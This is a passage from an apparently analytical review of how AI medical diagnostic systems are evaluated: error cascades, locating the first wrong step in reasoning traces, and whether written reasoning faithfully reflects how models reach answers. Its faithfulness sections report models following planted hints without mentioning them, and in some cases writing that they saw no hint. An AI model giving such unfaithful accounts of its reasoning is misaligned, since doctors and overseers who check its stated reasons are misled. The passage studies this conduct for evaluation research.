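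But a low cost doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since a lucky guess costs least of all. *DDx-TRACE* shows that current models sometimes name the right disease without the evidence to support it. At 83% accuracy, MAI-DxO also misdiagnosed about 50 of the 304 patients. It may never have considered the right disease in some of these cases, and may have ordered the right test but misread the result in others. The published accuracy and cost don't distinguish between these errors, but the benchmark records which evidence the system requested, so someone could try to identify them by reviewing the cases.

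## How can the step where an error began be found?

When MAI-DxO gets a case wrong, a reviewer might find that the system left the right disease off its list and also misread a scan. Either mistake could explain the wrong diagnosis, and the case record can't show which one did. To find out, an evaluator has to correct one mistake, rerun the rest of the case and see whether the diagnosis changes.

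### Correcting the earlier stages

This takes two tests on the same cases. In a carry-forward test, each stage receives the system's own earlier results, right or wrong. In a reference-input test, each stage receives the correct results of the earlier stages. An error is cascading if it disappears when the evaluator corrects the earlier stages, and residual if it remains. Over a whole set of cases:

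cascading error = accuracy with correct earlier results − accuracy with the system's own

residual error = 100% − accuracy with correct earlier results

Suppose a system diagnoses a hundred breathless patients, including the woman with the swollen calf. It first summarises each patient's problem, then makes a diagnosis from the summary alone. The summary is correct for 70 patients. The diagnosis is correct for 90% of the patients whose summary is correct, but for only 20% of those whose summary is wrong, for example because it leaves out the knee operation.

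| Summary | Patients | Right diagnoses from the system's own summary | Right diagnoses from a correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong | 30 | 6 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 90 |

The system makes 31 wrong diagnoses on its own. Correct summaries would reduce that to 10, so 21 of the errors are cascading and 10 are residual. Three of the 10 patients with residual errors also had a bad summary. A reviewer reading their records would naturally blame the summary, but correcting it would not have prevented the wrong diagnosis.

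The 27 in the table depends on the assumption that the 30 patients with bad summaries are no harder to diagnose from a good summary than the other 70. They may well be harder, because a confusing history makes both summarizing and diagnosing difficult. If the system diagnosed only 18 of the 30 correctly from a good summary, the total would be 81, and the split would be 12 points cascading and 19 residual. An evaluator with only the carry-forward results has to guess how many of the 30 the system would get right, but one who runs the reference-input test on all hundred patients can measure it directly.

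Two smaller cautions apply even when someone runs both tests. The 21 is a net figure, because the system might use a good summary and still misdiagnose some of the six patients it diagnosed correctly from a bad one. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different tries, so a diagnosis that changes after a correction might have changed anyway. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents' failures, adds that re-running a case from an early step also re-runs every later step, so an early step that had nothing to do with the failure can seem to matter. The remedy is to compare many corrected runs with many uncorrected ones that restart from the same point.

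### Comparing cases without correcting anything

*MedAtlas* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared cases that went wrong early with cases that did not, without making the correction. It tested 11 models on 804 patient cases, presented in rounds of images and questions. It divided each model's second-round accuracy in cases with a first-round mistake by its second-round accuracy in cases without one. It treated a ratio near 1 as a sign that early mistakes do little harm, and a ratio below about 0.7 as a sign that they spread. For the invented system above, the ratio would be 20/90, or 0.22.

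But the two groups contain different patients. Suppose a model is given 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. In each round it gets 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones right, and its first answer doesn't affect its second.

| First round | Easy cases | Hard cases | Second-round accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 25 | 53 of 70, or 76% |
| Wrong | 5 | 25 | 17 of 30, or 57% |

The ratio is 0.75 even though no error has spread, because hard cases make up most of the group with early mistakes. Xu and colleagues report 0.74 for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and 0.72 for a model from Moonshot AI. A difference in difficulty of this size could produce either figure.

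A second bias raises the ratio, because later questions can reveal the answers to earlier ones. For example, a second-round question about which ligament the MRI shows to be torn reveals that an MRI was the right next test. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a ratio of 1.00, which might mean that it recovers from its mistakes on its own or that the later questions corrected them. A modest difference in difficulty can't explain the lowest ratios, 0.16 and 0.20. However, they belong to two models for which the paper reports identical scores on several other measures, so some of those figures may be copying errors.

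### A collapse that starts too early

In *ASCENT*, Choi and colleagues ran both kinds of test. The model reads a patient's record section by section, for example the history, then the physical examination, then the laboratory results. After each section, it names the diseases or organ systems to suspect, which doctors call an impression. In the main test, the model sees the doctors' impressions from the earlier sections, while in the other, called rollout, it sees its own.

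The researchers score impressions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's impressions that were right with the share of the reference impressions that the model named. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the main test, fell from 0.72 to 0.10 when it worked from its own impressions.

| Section of the record | F1 with the doctors' earlier impressions | F1 with o3-mini's own |
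|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Step 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Step 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Step 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

The 0.52 drop in the model's score in the first row can't be right if only the source of the earlier impressions changed between the two tests. Before Step 1 the model has read only the patient's main complaint, and the paper defines that section as having no impression. The model has nothing to carry forward at Step 1, so its input should be the same in both tests. The results may therefore not show as much cascading error as they first appear to.

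The appendix on the rollout test describes the same 305 test problems and the same judging procedure, and mentions no other change. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt layout or the way a program extracted the answers, and that difference may have lowered the later scores too. The score for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B that the researchers had trained on *ASCENT* fell even further, from 0.54 to 0.01. That is suspiciously low for a model that was still given all the patient's findings.

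Choi and colleagues also report that o3-mini gave a wrong impression in 275 of 305 cases and never recovered at a later step, which they call a fundamental obstacle to clinical use. However, these "cases" appear to be single test problems rather than patients. The test set contains 305 problems from roughly 124 patients, and each problem covers one section of a record. Such a problem has no later step at which the model could recover. The overall F1 of 0.10 fits this reading, because 30 right answers out of 305 is 9.8%.

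Another experiment in the same paper suggests, by contrast, that wrong impressions don't ruin later reasoning. In 75 cases, the researchers replaced the most recent earlier impression with one that was too broad, too specific or unrelated to the patient, or swapped the impressions of two consecutive steps. The F1 of o3-mini was 0.67 with the original impressions and between 0.62 and 0.68 with the altered ones. An unrelated diagnosis lowered it by only 0.02.

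The trained Qwen model's score fell sharply to 0.15 when the earlier impression was too broad, but it scored 0.63 when the impression was unrelated. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to treat the earlier impression as a summary of the case, so it had little information when the impression was vague but could easily reject an absurd one.

These altered impressions are a milder test than a real rollout, in which the model writes every earlier impression and its mistakes are probably more convincing than an unrelated disease. But the test changes only what the researchers describe, so its results are better evidence than the fall to 0.10. They suggest that o3-mini was fairly resistant to a single bad impression.

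### A marking rule that creates a cascade

*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests models' reading of chest X-rays in up to four stages. The model first decides whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. It then judges whether an outline drawn around the finding needs major correction, chooses how to correct it, and finally describes the finding's location, spread, severity and main side. The researchers tested 14 models on 2,100 X-rays.

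One of their two settings is a proper reference-input test. Whenever the model answers wrongly, the researchers replace its answer in the conversation with the right one before continuing. The other setting only resembles a carry-forward test, because once a model fails a stage, every later stage counts as wrong whatever the model answers. Applied to the hundred breathless patients, this rule would count the six lucky diagnoses as failures, lowering accuracy from 69% to 63% and raising the apparent cascading error from 21 points to 27.

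The distortion is clear at the second stage, a yes-or-no question that most models answered about as well as a coin toss. With correct earlier answers, the Chinese model GLM-4.6V got 50.0% right. Under the strict rule it got 31.9%, because it lost credit for its later guesses in the many cases where it had failed the first stage. Since the model was guessing at the second stage anyway, earlier mistakes could not have made its answers worse, so the 18-point difference is not cascading error, though it looks like it.

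On average, correct earlier answers raised the score by 6.9 points at the second stage, 1.1 at the third and 10.0 at the fourth. The researchers conclude that the second and fourth stages are more vulnerable to earlier errors. Since the strict rule can only lower the comparison score, these gains are upper limits on the cascading error, which may be much smaller.

The figures for residual errors are more reliable because they depend only on the reference-input test. Even when given correct results from every earlier stage, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed the third stage correctly in 10.9% of cases and the fourth in 35.3%. All-or-nothing marking makes these results look worse than they are, as it did in the study by Rao and colleagues. Gemini answered the fourth stage's individual questions correctly between 57% and 88% of the time. Correcting the outline was hard however it was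 marked. Models had to pick the points where the outline should expand, and none did so correctly in more than 22.3% of cases.

### How much do corrections help?

The best example of a real carry-forward test comes from chemistry. In *ChemArgus*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models competition-level problems made up of linked sub-questions. They asked each problem in three ways: all at once, one sub-question at a time with the model's own earlier answers in view, and one at a time with the correct answer to the preceding sub-question. They scored all three the same way, with partial credit. The table shows the percentage of marks that four of the models earned when they could see the problems' images.

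| Model | Whole problem at once | Own earlier answers | Correct preceding answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.2 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 |

The cascading error is the gap between the last two columns. Some models also took the test with written descriptions of the images or with a separate image-reading tool, which makes 25 runs in all. The gap averaged 1.6 points across these runs and was largest for Claude Opus 5, at 5.5 points. Even when given the correct preceding answer, the models lost about 60% of the marks on average, so their errors in these problems were overwhelmingly residual.

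The 1.6 points may underestimate the effect of cascading errors. In the second version, the model saw all its earlier answers, while in the third it saw only the correct answer to the previous sub-question. Some models may have gained from the correct answer and lost from the missing context. Even so, the effect could be much larger only if the missing context lowered scores enough to cancel most of the gain.

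Asking the sub-questions one at a time, without correcting anything, raised scores by an average of 3.7 points over asking them all at once, more than twice the gain from supplying the correct answers. Dividing a task into stages therefore changes how well a model does it, and an evaluator who tests a system stage by stage may overrate its performance on the whole problem at once. Guo and colleagues are inconsistent about what to call the two gaps. In their abstract, they attribute the gap between the first two columns to the difficulty of integrating a whole problem, but in their methods section they call it error propagation. The abstract's explanation fits the design better, because the model works from its own answers in both columns.

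In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found much larger effects with pictures and videos. They divided ten tasks, from adding up dice to working out causes in traffic scenes, into 46 smaller ones. They then tested 12 models on each smaller task with and without the correct answers to the tasks it depends on.

| Kind of task | Accuracy with no earlier answers | Accuracy with correct earlier answers | Share of errors that disappeared |
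|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about half |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

High-level reasoning appears to be the models' greatest weakness in the first column, which shows unaided accuracy. When the models are given the earlier answers, cognitive tasks move from last place to second, and the most persistent errors are in judging space and time. An engineer who relied on unaided accuracy would probably have worked on high-level reasoning instead of spatial and temporal judgment.

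"Cascading" may be too strong a word for the 54%, however. In the unaided condition, the model sees only the final question and never answers the earlier ones, so its own mistakes on them don't enter the test. The supplied answers also come with their questions, which show the model how to break the problem down. Hu and colleagues' tests with wrong answers give good reason to think that this matters. On perception and spatial tasks, all 12 models did worse with wrong answers than with none, but on cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 did better. In long chains of planned actions, a wrong answer to the previous step eventually helped about as much as a right one.

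The wrong answers were chosen at random from the possible answers, so the models may have easily ignored them while still benefiting from the questions. A carry-forward test with the same sub-questions would separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers, because only the correctness of the answers would differ between the two tests.

Supplying correct earlier results can also reveal the later answer. In *ASCENT*, when new findings don't change the diagnosis, the right response is to keep the previous impression, so a model can score well by copying what the researchers supplied. A summary such as "Sudden breathlessness after knee surgery, with a swollen calf" comes close to naming an embolism, so a system that does well after reading it may be relying more on the summary writer's reasoning than on its own ability to diagnose.

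### Which repair gets the credit

The stage with the lowest score is often not the best one for an engineer to fix first. Hu and colleagues gave models the correct answer to one earlier sub-question at a time and found that the most useful answer alone produced 84% of the gain from supplying them all. It was rarely the answer that models were worst at finding themselves. In the tasks with the most sub-questions, the most useful answer produced 76% of the full gain, while the answer to the sub-question that models found hardest produced 36%. Scores by stage don't measure how much the final answer depends on each stage.

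When there are two faults, the credit for repairing one also depends on whether someone has already repaired the other. Suppose a system diagnoses 40% of breathless patients correctly. Correcting only its summaries raises this to 50%, correcting only its X-ray readings raises it to 60%, and correcting both raises it to 90%.

| Order of repair | Gain from correct summaries | Gain from correct X-ray readings |
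|---|---|---|
| Summaries first | 10 points | 40 points |
| X-ray readings first | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average of the two orders | 20 points | 30 points |

Each repair adds 20 points more when it is made second than when it is made first, so someone who repairs the summaries first will conclude that the X-ray readings were the main problem, and vice versa. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026), which evaluates repairs that language models propose, uses this kind of difference to measure how much two components interact.

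The problem is worse in extreme cases. If the system says "pneumonia" only when it both overlooks the calf and misreads the shadow on the X-ray, correcting either mistake prevents the wrong diagnosis. Each mistake then looks fully responsible, and the blame adds up to 200%. If the system makes both mistakes but either would be enough on its own, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither looks responsible.

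The bottom row of the table shows the Shapley value, a common compromise from game theory. It averages the gain from each repair over every possible order of repairs, so the shares always add up to the total. In both extreme cases it splits the blame equally, as *Causal Agent Replay* explains for the first and *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, explains for the second. The method takes a lot of computation, because a system with eight stages has 256 combinations of corrected and uncorrected stages, and each needs many runs. The shares can also be misleading. The summaries' share is 20 points, but an engineer who fixes only the summaries will gain 10.

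A simpler rule is to attribute the failure to the earliest mistake left uncorrected. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) applies this rule to a chain of three models, in which one proposes an answer, the second solves the task and the third reviews the solution. The rule always identifies a single mistake and needs no extra runs. But if the system overlooked the calf and then misread the X-ray, the rule selects the first mistake even when correcting it would not have changed the result.

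### The first wrong step in a written trace

Errors are easiest to correct when the work has fixed stages, which a reasoning trace doesn't have. Researchers often look for the first wrong step in a trace, a task called first-error localisation. The natural method is to read from the top and stop at the first step that doesn't follow from what came before.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this often finds where a mistake shows rather than where it began. Suppose a system writes that the woman's calf is swollen because of her knee operation, that nothing else suggests a clot, and that the shadow on her X-ray must therefore be an infection. The first two steps sound reasonable, so a reader will probably object to the third, but the error began in the first, where the system explained away the best evidence for an embolism.

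The PRO method uses a language model to check whether each passage of the trace follows from what came before and supports what comes next. If a passage follows from what came before but doesn't support what comes next, the method splits it and the passage after it into smaller steps and checks again. It then selects up to five possible sources of the error and rewrites each one. If the rewritten version fits its surroundings, that counts as evidence against the original. The model uses all these results to choose one step as the source.

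The researchers tested PRO with four language models on school mathematics problems, where people had marked the first error, and on medical traces with planted errors. The table shows how often PRO identified the right step in faulty traces and how often it correctly found no error in sound ones.

| Model doing the checking | Mathematics: first error found | Mathematics: sound traces recognised | Medicine: first error found | Medicine: sound traces recognised |
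|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 94% | 40% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77% | 91% | 38% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 95% | 42% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 93% | 27% | 87% |

The method works fairly well for school mathematics and poorly for medicine. If DeepSeek-V3.2 checked 50 faulty and 50 sound medical traces, it would find the first error in about 21 of the faulty ones and report an error in about 26 of the sound ones. Medical statements are often plausible on their own, which makes it harder to see where a trace went wrong. These models are well behind the current best, so newer ones would probably do better.

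Looking in both directions seems to help. On the shortest version of an arithmetic puzzle, PRO and a method that only reads forward did about equally well. On the longest version, PRO scored 57% and the forward-only method scored 47%. On medical traces, PRO found more first errors than the forward-only method with all four models, but it also raised more false alarms with all four.

The rewriting step shows that a repaired passage fits the text around it. This is weaker evidence than a full correction, because PRO doesn't rerun the rest of the case to see whether the final answer changes. For the invented trace, the step could show that a more careful sentence about the calf no longer leads to "nothing else suggests a clot", but not that the system would then have diagnosed an embolism.

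### When the system has to draw up the steps

A reference-input test supplies the division of the problem along with the correct results, so it can't detect a system that divides the problem badly. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined this by taking help away gradually. They used 2,417 questions that require a reader to combine facts from several paragraphs, and tested nine models in three versions of the task:

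- The model receives the sub-questions and their answers, and only has to say which answers each sub-question depends on.
- The model receives the sub-questions, and has to answer them, cite the evidence and work out how they depend on each other.
- The model receives only the original question and the paragraphs, and has to draw up everything itself.

Each time the researchers gave the models another part of the work, the most common failure moved to that part. In the first version, the models could only make mistakes in the links, and the better models made few. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.99 on the links. In the second, the most common failure for eight of the nine models was a step with both a wrong answer and wrong evidence. In the third, it was a missing step or a wrong structure, again for eight of the nine.

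Some models were worse at dividing longer problems into steps. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B recovered 92% of the reference steps for two-step questions but only 59% for four-step questions, where it left out about one step per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recovered 92% for four-step questions, so a good model can divide problems of this size.

How a question is divided also affects attempts to find the faulty step. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B answer each sub-question ten times and measured how much its answers varied. When the final answer was wrong, the step with the least consistent answers was the first wrong one 70% of the time. This is useful, but guessing would often succeed too with so few steps, and the researchers had supplied the correct division. When they replaced the correct links with faulty ones that the model had drawn, the F1 of the final answers fell from 0.66 to 0.60.

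Some of the "missing" steps may not be errors. The researchers note that a question can be divided into steps in several valid ways, and their scoring allows for some differences in wording and detail but not for every valid alternative. A model that skips a step it doesn't need may therefore lose marks, as experienced doctors did in medical exams.

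## Does written reasoning show how an AI system reached its answer?

A reviewer who marks the first wrong step in a trace has found an error in the written reasoning. Whether that error led the system to its answer depends on the trace's faithfulness, which is how closely the trace reflects the process that produced the answer.

A trace can serve as an argument for the answer or as a record of what caused it. A reader can check the reasons in an argument against the patient and the medical literature, regardless of where those reasons came from. But a trace can be wrong as a record even when its medical statements are true. Suppose the AI system correctly diagnoses the woman's embolism and cites her swollen calf. The calf is a good reason for the diagnosis, but the system may have answered "embolism" only because her referral letter mentioned the hospital's clot clinic. It would then give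 the same answer for a pneumonia patient with a similar letter.

| Conclusion | What the trace must be |
|---|---|
| The step from a shadow on the X-ray to infection is too quick | An argument |
| A doctor can confirm the stated reasons before she treats the patient | An argument |
| The system said "pneumonia" because it misread the shadow | A faithful record |
| The consultant's opinion did not sway the system | A faithful record |
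| The system will be right about similar patients because its reasoning is sound | A faithful record |

Written reasoning can serve as an argument for an answer or as a record of how the system reached it, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, argues that doctors could use a model's stated reasons to clear up disagreements with it, which requires only an argument. The review also defines "reasoning behaviour" as the flow of logic that leads to a conclusion, which only a faithful record would show.

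### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add a detail to the question that shouldn't affect the answer. For the breathless woman, it might be a note that the consultant suspects pneumonia. If the system then switches from embolism to pneumonia but writes only about the fever and the shadow, its trace has left out the note that changed its answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 medical exam questions and added a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

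| Model | Right without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | About half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Between 72% and 82% of all answers switched to the hinted option, so the models would have chosen few of these wrong options without the hint. However, the hint was very blunt, and a system that accepts a user's statement of the correct answer may simply be deferring to the user. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the system weighs symptoms. The researchers also read only the explanations they had asked for. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually reason at length in text that the user doesn't see, and they may have mentioned the hint there.

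*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the reasoning and the final answers of 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint on questions from two general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The answer didn't mention the hint in more than half of these cases, but the hint was missing from both the answer and the preceding reasoning in only 11.8%. An evaluator who wants a record of what influenced an answer should therefore read the reasoning that comes before it, if the developer makes it available.

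These tests go back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and the models followed the cues without mentioning them. Afolabi's team also tried a position cue, giving the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always B. The models then wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so models may now be less susceptible to this cue, at least on medical exam questions.

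In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young's figures are much higher, but Young used different models and hints and counted mentions differently.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a trace doesn't mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning doesn't explain a model's answers, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can still be faithful. The second position has some merit, because the consultant's note might lead the system to look harder for signs of pneumonia, and the system might then really base its diagnosis on the fever and the shadow. But a reviewer who wants to prevent the error still needs to know about the note, because without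 it the system would have diagnosed an embolism.

### Removing a reason

Another test is to remove a reason the model gave and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi's team had each model support every step with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the models often made up their reasons afterwards.

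An AI system may use a finding and still give the same answer when that finding is deleted, because the remaining findings are enough. The woman's operation, her swollen calf and her sudden breathlessness all point to a clot. If an evaluator deletes any one of them, embolism is still the best diagnosis, so none of them appears to matter. A careful doctor's diagnosis would stay the same too. Similarly, when either of two faults is enough to cause an error, correcting only one leaves the error in place, so that fault appears not to matter.

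Afolabi and colleagues' figures suggest that removing text harmed answers more often than it improved them, although their paper reports the opposite. They calculated the improvement rate only among questions the model had got wrong and the harm rate only among those it had got right. GPT-5 had 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. The published figures imply that removals corrected about a third of the wrong answers and spoiled about 5% of the right ones, or roughly 3 gains and 5 losses per hundred questions. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

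In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed clinical concepts that six models had cited when answering 150 exam questions. Only 23% of the removals changed the answer. The rate was 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts.

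Much of the paradox may come from the questions. An easy question usually contains several clues to the same answer, so the model still gets it right after losing one. Consistent with this, the score rose with the difficulty of the question.

Random variation may explain more of the score, which counts every changed answer as evidence that the removed concept mattered. The model OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so its answer would often change even if nothing were removed. The score was also highest for the questions on which models were least consistent, as one would expect if chance caused many of the changes.

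The paper's worked example, a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, raises a further doubt. The model cites DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as one of its concepts, and Bolla and colleagues count it as a cause of the answer because removing it changed the answer. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion and doesn't appear in the case description, so it is unclear what they removed.

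A better version of the test would remove all the cited findings together and, separately, the same number of uncited findings, repeating both many times. If the answer changed much more often when the cited findings were removed, that would be evidence that the model relied on them.

### Changing the trace

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each one depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence it, but an explanation written afterwards can't. An evaluator has to alter the written reasoning to learn whether the answer depends on it. Deleting a finding from the question only shows whether the answer depends on that finding.

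Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and replaced it with meaningless filler. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the reasoning. The results varied widely between tasks. Models relied most on their written reasoning for one set of algebra problems and one set of logic problems, possibly because they couldn't do those problems well without writing out the steps. If so, written reasoning may be most informative when the system needs it to solve the problem, much as doctors work step by step mainly through difficult cases.

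Later work confirms that traces can affect answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted sentences in models' reasoning that told them, for example, to avoid naming Einstein. The planted reasoning changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose its influence. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues found that models were often less accurate on medical images when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. The team suspects that models start from an uncertain view of the image and that the reasoning makes this worse. If so, the original fault lies in perception.

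Tests that use altered traces have their own confound, because a model may follow a planted step only because it defers to whatever text it receives. Such a result doesn't show that the model would have relied on a step of its own. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes this deference as a dominant problem in tests of medical image models. The altered impressions in *ASCENT* also came from the researchers, so the same confound may apply there.

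### Ratings that don't follow from the answers

Evaluators can sometimes catch an unfaithful record without changing anything. RoB 2, a tool for judging flaws in medical trials, has rules that turn a reviewer's answers into a rating. If a model answers the questions and then gives a rating that the rules don't produce, it can't have reached the rating by applying those rules to those answers. A matching rating doesn't prove that the model applied the rules, because it could have chosen the rating first and fitted the answers to it.

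Huang and colleagues compared an expert rating with each model's own rating and with the rating obtained by applying the rules to the model's answers. The table shows four of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Own rating right, derived rating wrong | Own rating wrong, derived rating right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 635 of 2,769 (23%) | 170 (6%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 974 of 3,129 (31%) | 245 (8%) |
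| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,110 of 3,129 (35%) | 240 (8%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 759 of 3,119 (24%) | 976 (31%) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models often get "the right answer for the wrong reasons", but the paper's counts can't all be correct. The two ratings must differ in every case the table counts, and it counts 805 cases (29%) for Gemini. Elsewhere the paper reports that Gemini's two ratings differed only 12.4% of the time. The same contradiction appears for all ten models.

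The paper's accuracy figures don't fit the counts either. Based on the counts, Gemini's own ratings should be right about 17 percentage points more often than the derived ones, but the reported accuracy is slightly higher for the derived ratings (70.8%) than for Gemini's own (67.9%).

The accuracy and disagreement figures are at least compatible with each other, and they limit how common each kind of case can be. Let *b* be the percentage of cases in which only Gemini's own rating is right, and *c* the percentage in which only the derived rating is right. Then

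*c* − *b* = 70.8 − 67.9 = 2.9

*b* + *c* ≤ 12.4

It follows that *b*, the share of cases in which Gemini was right against its own answers, is at most about 4.8%. The reverse, *c*, was more common, at between 2.9% and about 7.7%. The counts conflict with two other sets of results, so they are probably wrong, but only the original data could confirm this.

A mismatch can also be legitimate, because RoB 2 leaves reviewers some discretion. In one example, Gemini found "some concerns" in four of the five domains and rated the trial as high risk overall. The paper calls this a severe violation, but RoB 2 allows it.

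Huang and colleagues also looked for correct ratings based on the wrong evidence, using an older version of the tool in which experts quote the sentences behind each rating. They call a correct rating a "blind guess" if the sentences the model chose overlap too little with the experts'. Blind guesses made up between 32% and 48% of all the models' ratings.

The paper's own example shows why it is too harsh to call an answer a guess when its evidence differs from the experts' reference. The question was whether missing data had distorted a trial of treatments for a skin disease. Gemini cited two sentences about how the trial's researchers had handled missing data and which patients they had analysed. The experts' reference was a sentence about the planned number of patients. Gemini's answer therefore counts as a guess, even though its evidence seems more relevant.

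### Comparing the shape of the reasoning

In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, five models diagnosed 50 published cases under three sets of instructions, producing 750 traces. GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a graph linking findings to the diagnoses they support or count against. The study then scored the similarity of pairs of graphs from 0 to 1.

The average similarity between two models' graphs was 0.488 when both models diagnosed a case correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that graphs capture something about reasoning that accuracy does not measure.

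The measure could hardly have detected a difference in medical content. In comparisons between cases, about 89% of the similarity score came from the graphs' form, such as how often a finding supports a diagnosis. Another 11% came from counting it as a match when both graphs lacked a certain kind of entry. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3%. Randomly shuffling the labels, so that a graph might link a swollen calf to asthma, still gave a score of 0.466.

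The similarity scores for unrelated patients show the problem most clearly. One model's graphs of two clinically dissimilar cases had an average similarity of 0.472. Graphs from two models that correctly diagnosed the same patient scored only 0.016 higher. A useful measure of medical reasoning should separate these situations easily. Wording is probably part of the problem, since the measure can count "swollen calf" and "calf swelling" as different findings.

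The measure does respond to form, since instructions to test the leading diagnosis against alternatives produced about a third more of the structure that distinguishes one diagnosis from another. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that right and wrong traces are about equally similar in form. But similarity doesn't show that the reasoning is good, because two models can write similar traces when they share a mistake.

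### Changing the model from inside

In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) started with written reasoning and then tried to alter a model's internal activity. OpenAI's o1 had answered 63 of 1,273 medical exam questions incorrectly. The researchers traced those 63 to their original sources and found that 14 lacked a necessary figure and 12 had ambiguities that the sources had since corrected.

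One of the ambiguous questions describes a baby with a heart murmur. The source later added that the baby had muscle spasms during a blood pressure reading, which points to DiGeorge syndrome. A reviewer who read o1's trace for the earlier version might have blamed the model's reasoning for a fault in the question. The model did not flag any of the 26 flawed questions, including this one.

The researchers sorted the other 37 errors into four groups: 11 in weighing information, 11 in choosing treatment, 9 in diagnostic reasoning and 6 in basic principles such as ethics and statistics. OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning hidden, so these groups describe errors in written explanations that the researchers had requested. They also left out right answers with faulty reasoning, which they call "silent failures".

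For the second part, they used a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. They picked features that were active around words typical of reasoning and strengthened those features while the model worked. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on the exam questions and from 70.8% to 73.9% on questions about research abstracts. Strengthening the features more made the reasoning considerably longer but didn't raise accuracy any further.

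This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about causes, because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the result. It doesn't yet support their error groups. They matched some features to the groups by judging what the features seemed to do, but didn't test whether strengthening a feature reduced the matching kind of error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the errors and the features came from different models. They also didn't strengthen randomly chosen features for comparison, so the improvement may have little to do with reasoning.

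### People's explanations can be unfaithful too

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that doctors don't know their own reasons either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

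The shoppers resemble the hospital residents who were misled by the banker's heart tracing, and AI models sometimes behave the same way. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models used a hint in a question to answer it but wrote that they had seen no hint.

Rejecting an AI system's written reasoning only because it may not show how the system reached its answer would be a double standard. Hospitals accept a doctor's note even though it may be an inaccurate history of her thinking. Her colleagues treat the note as an argument, checking whether the findings are real and whether they support the diagnosis. They can use an AI system's written reasoning in the same way.

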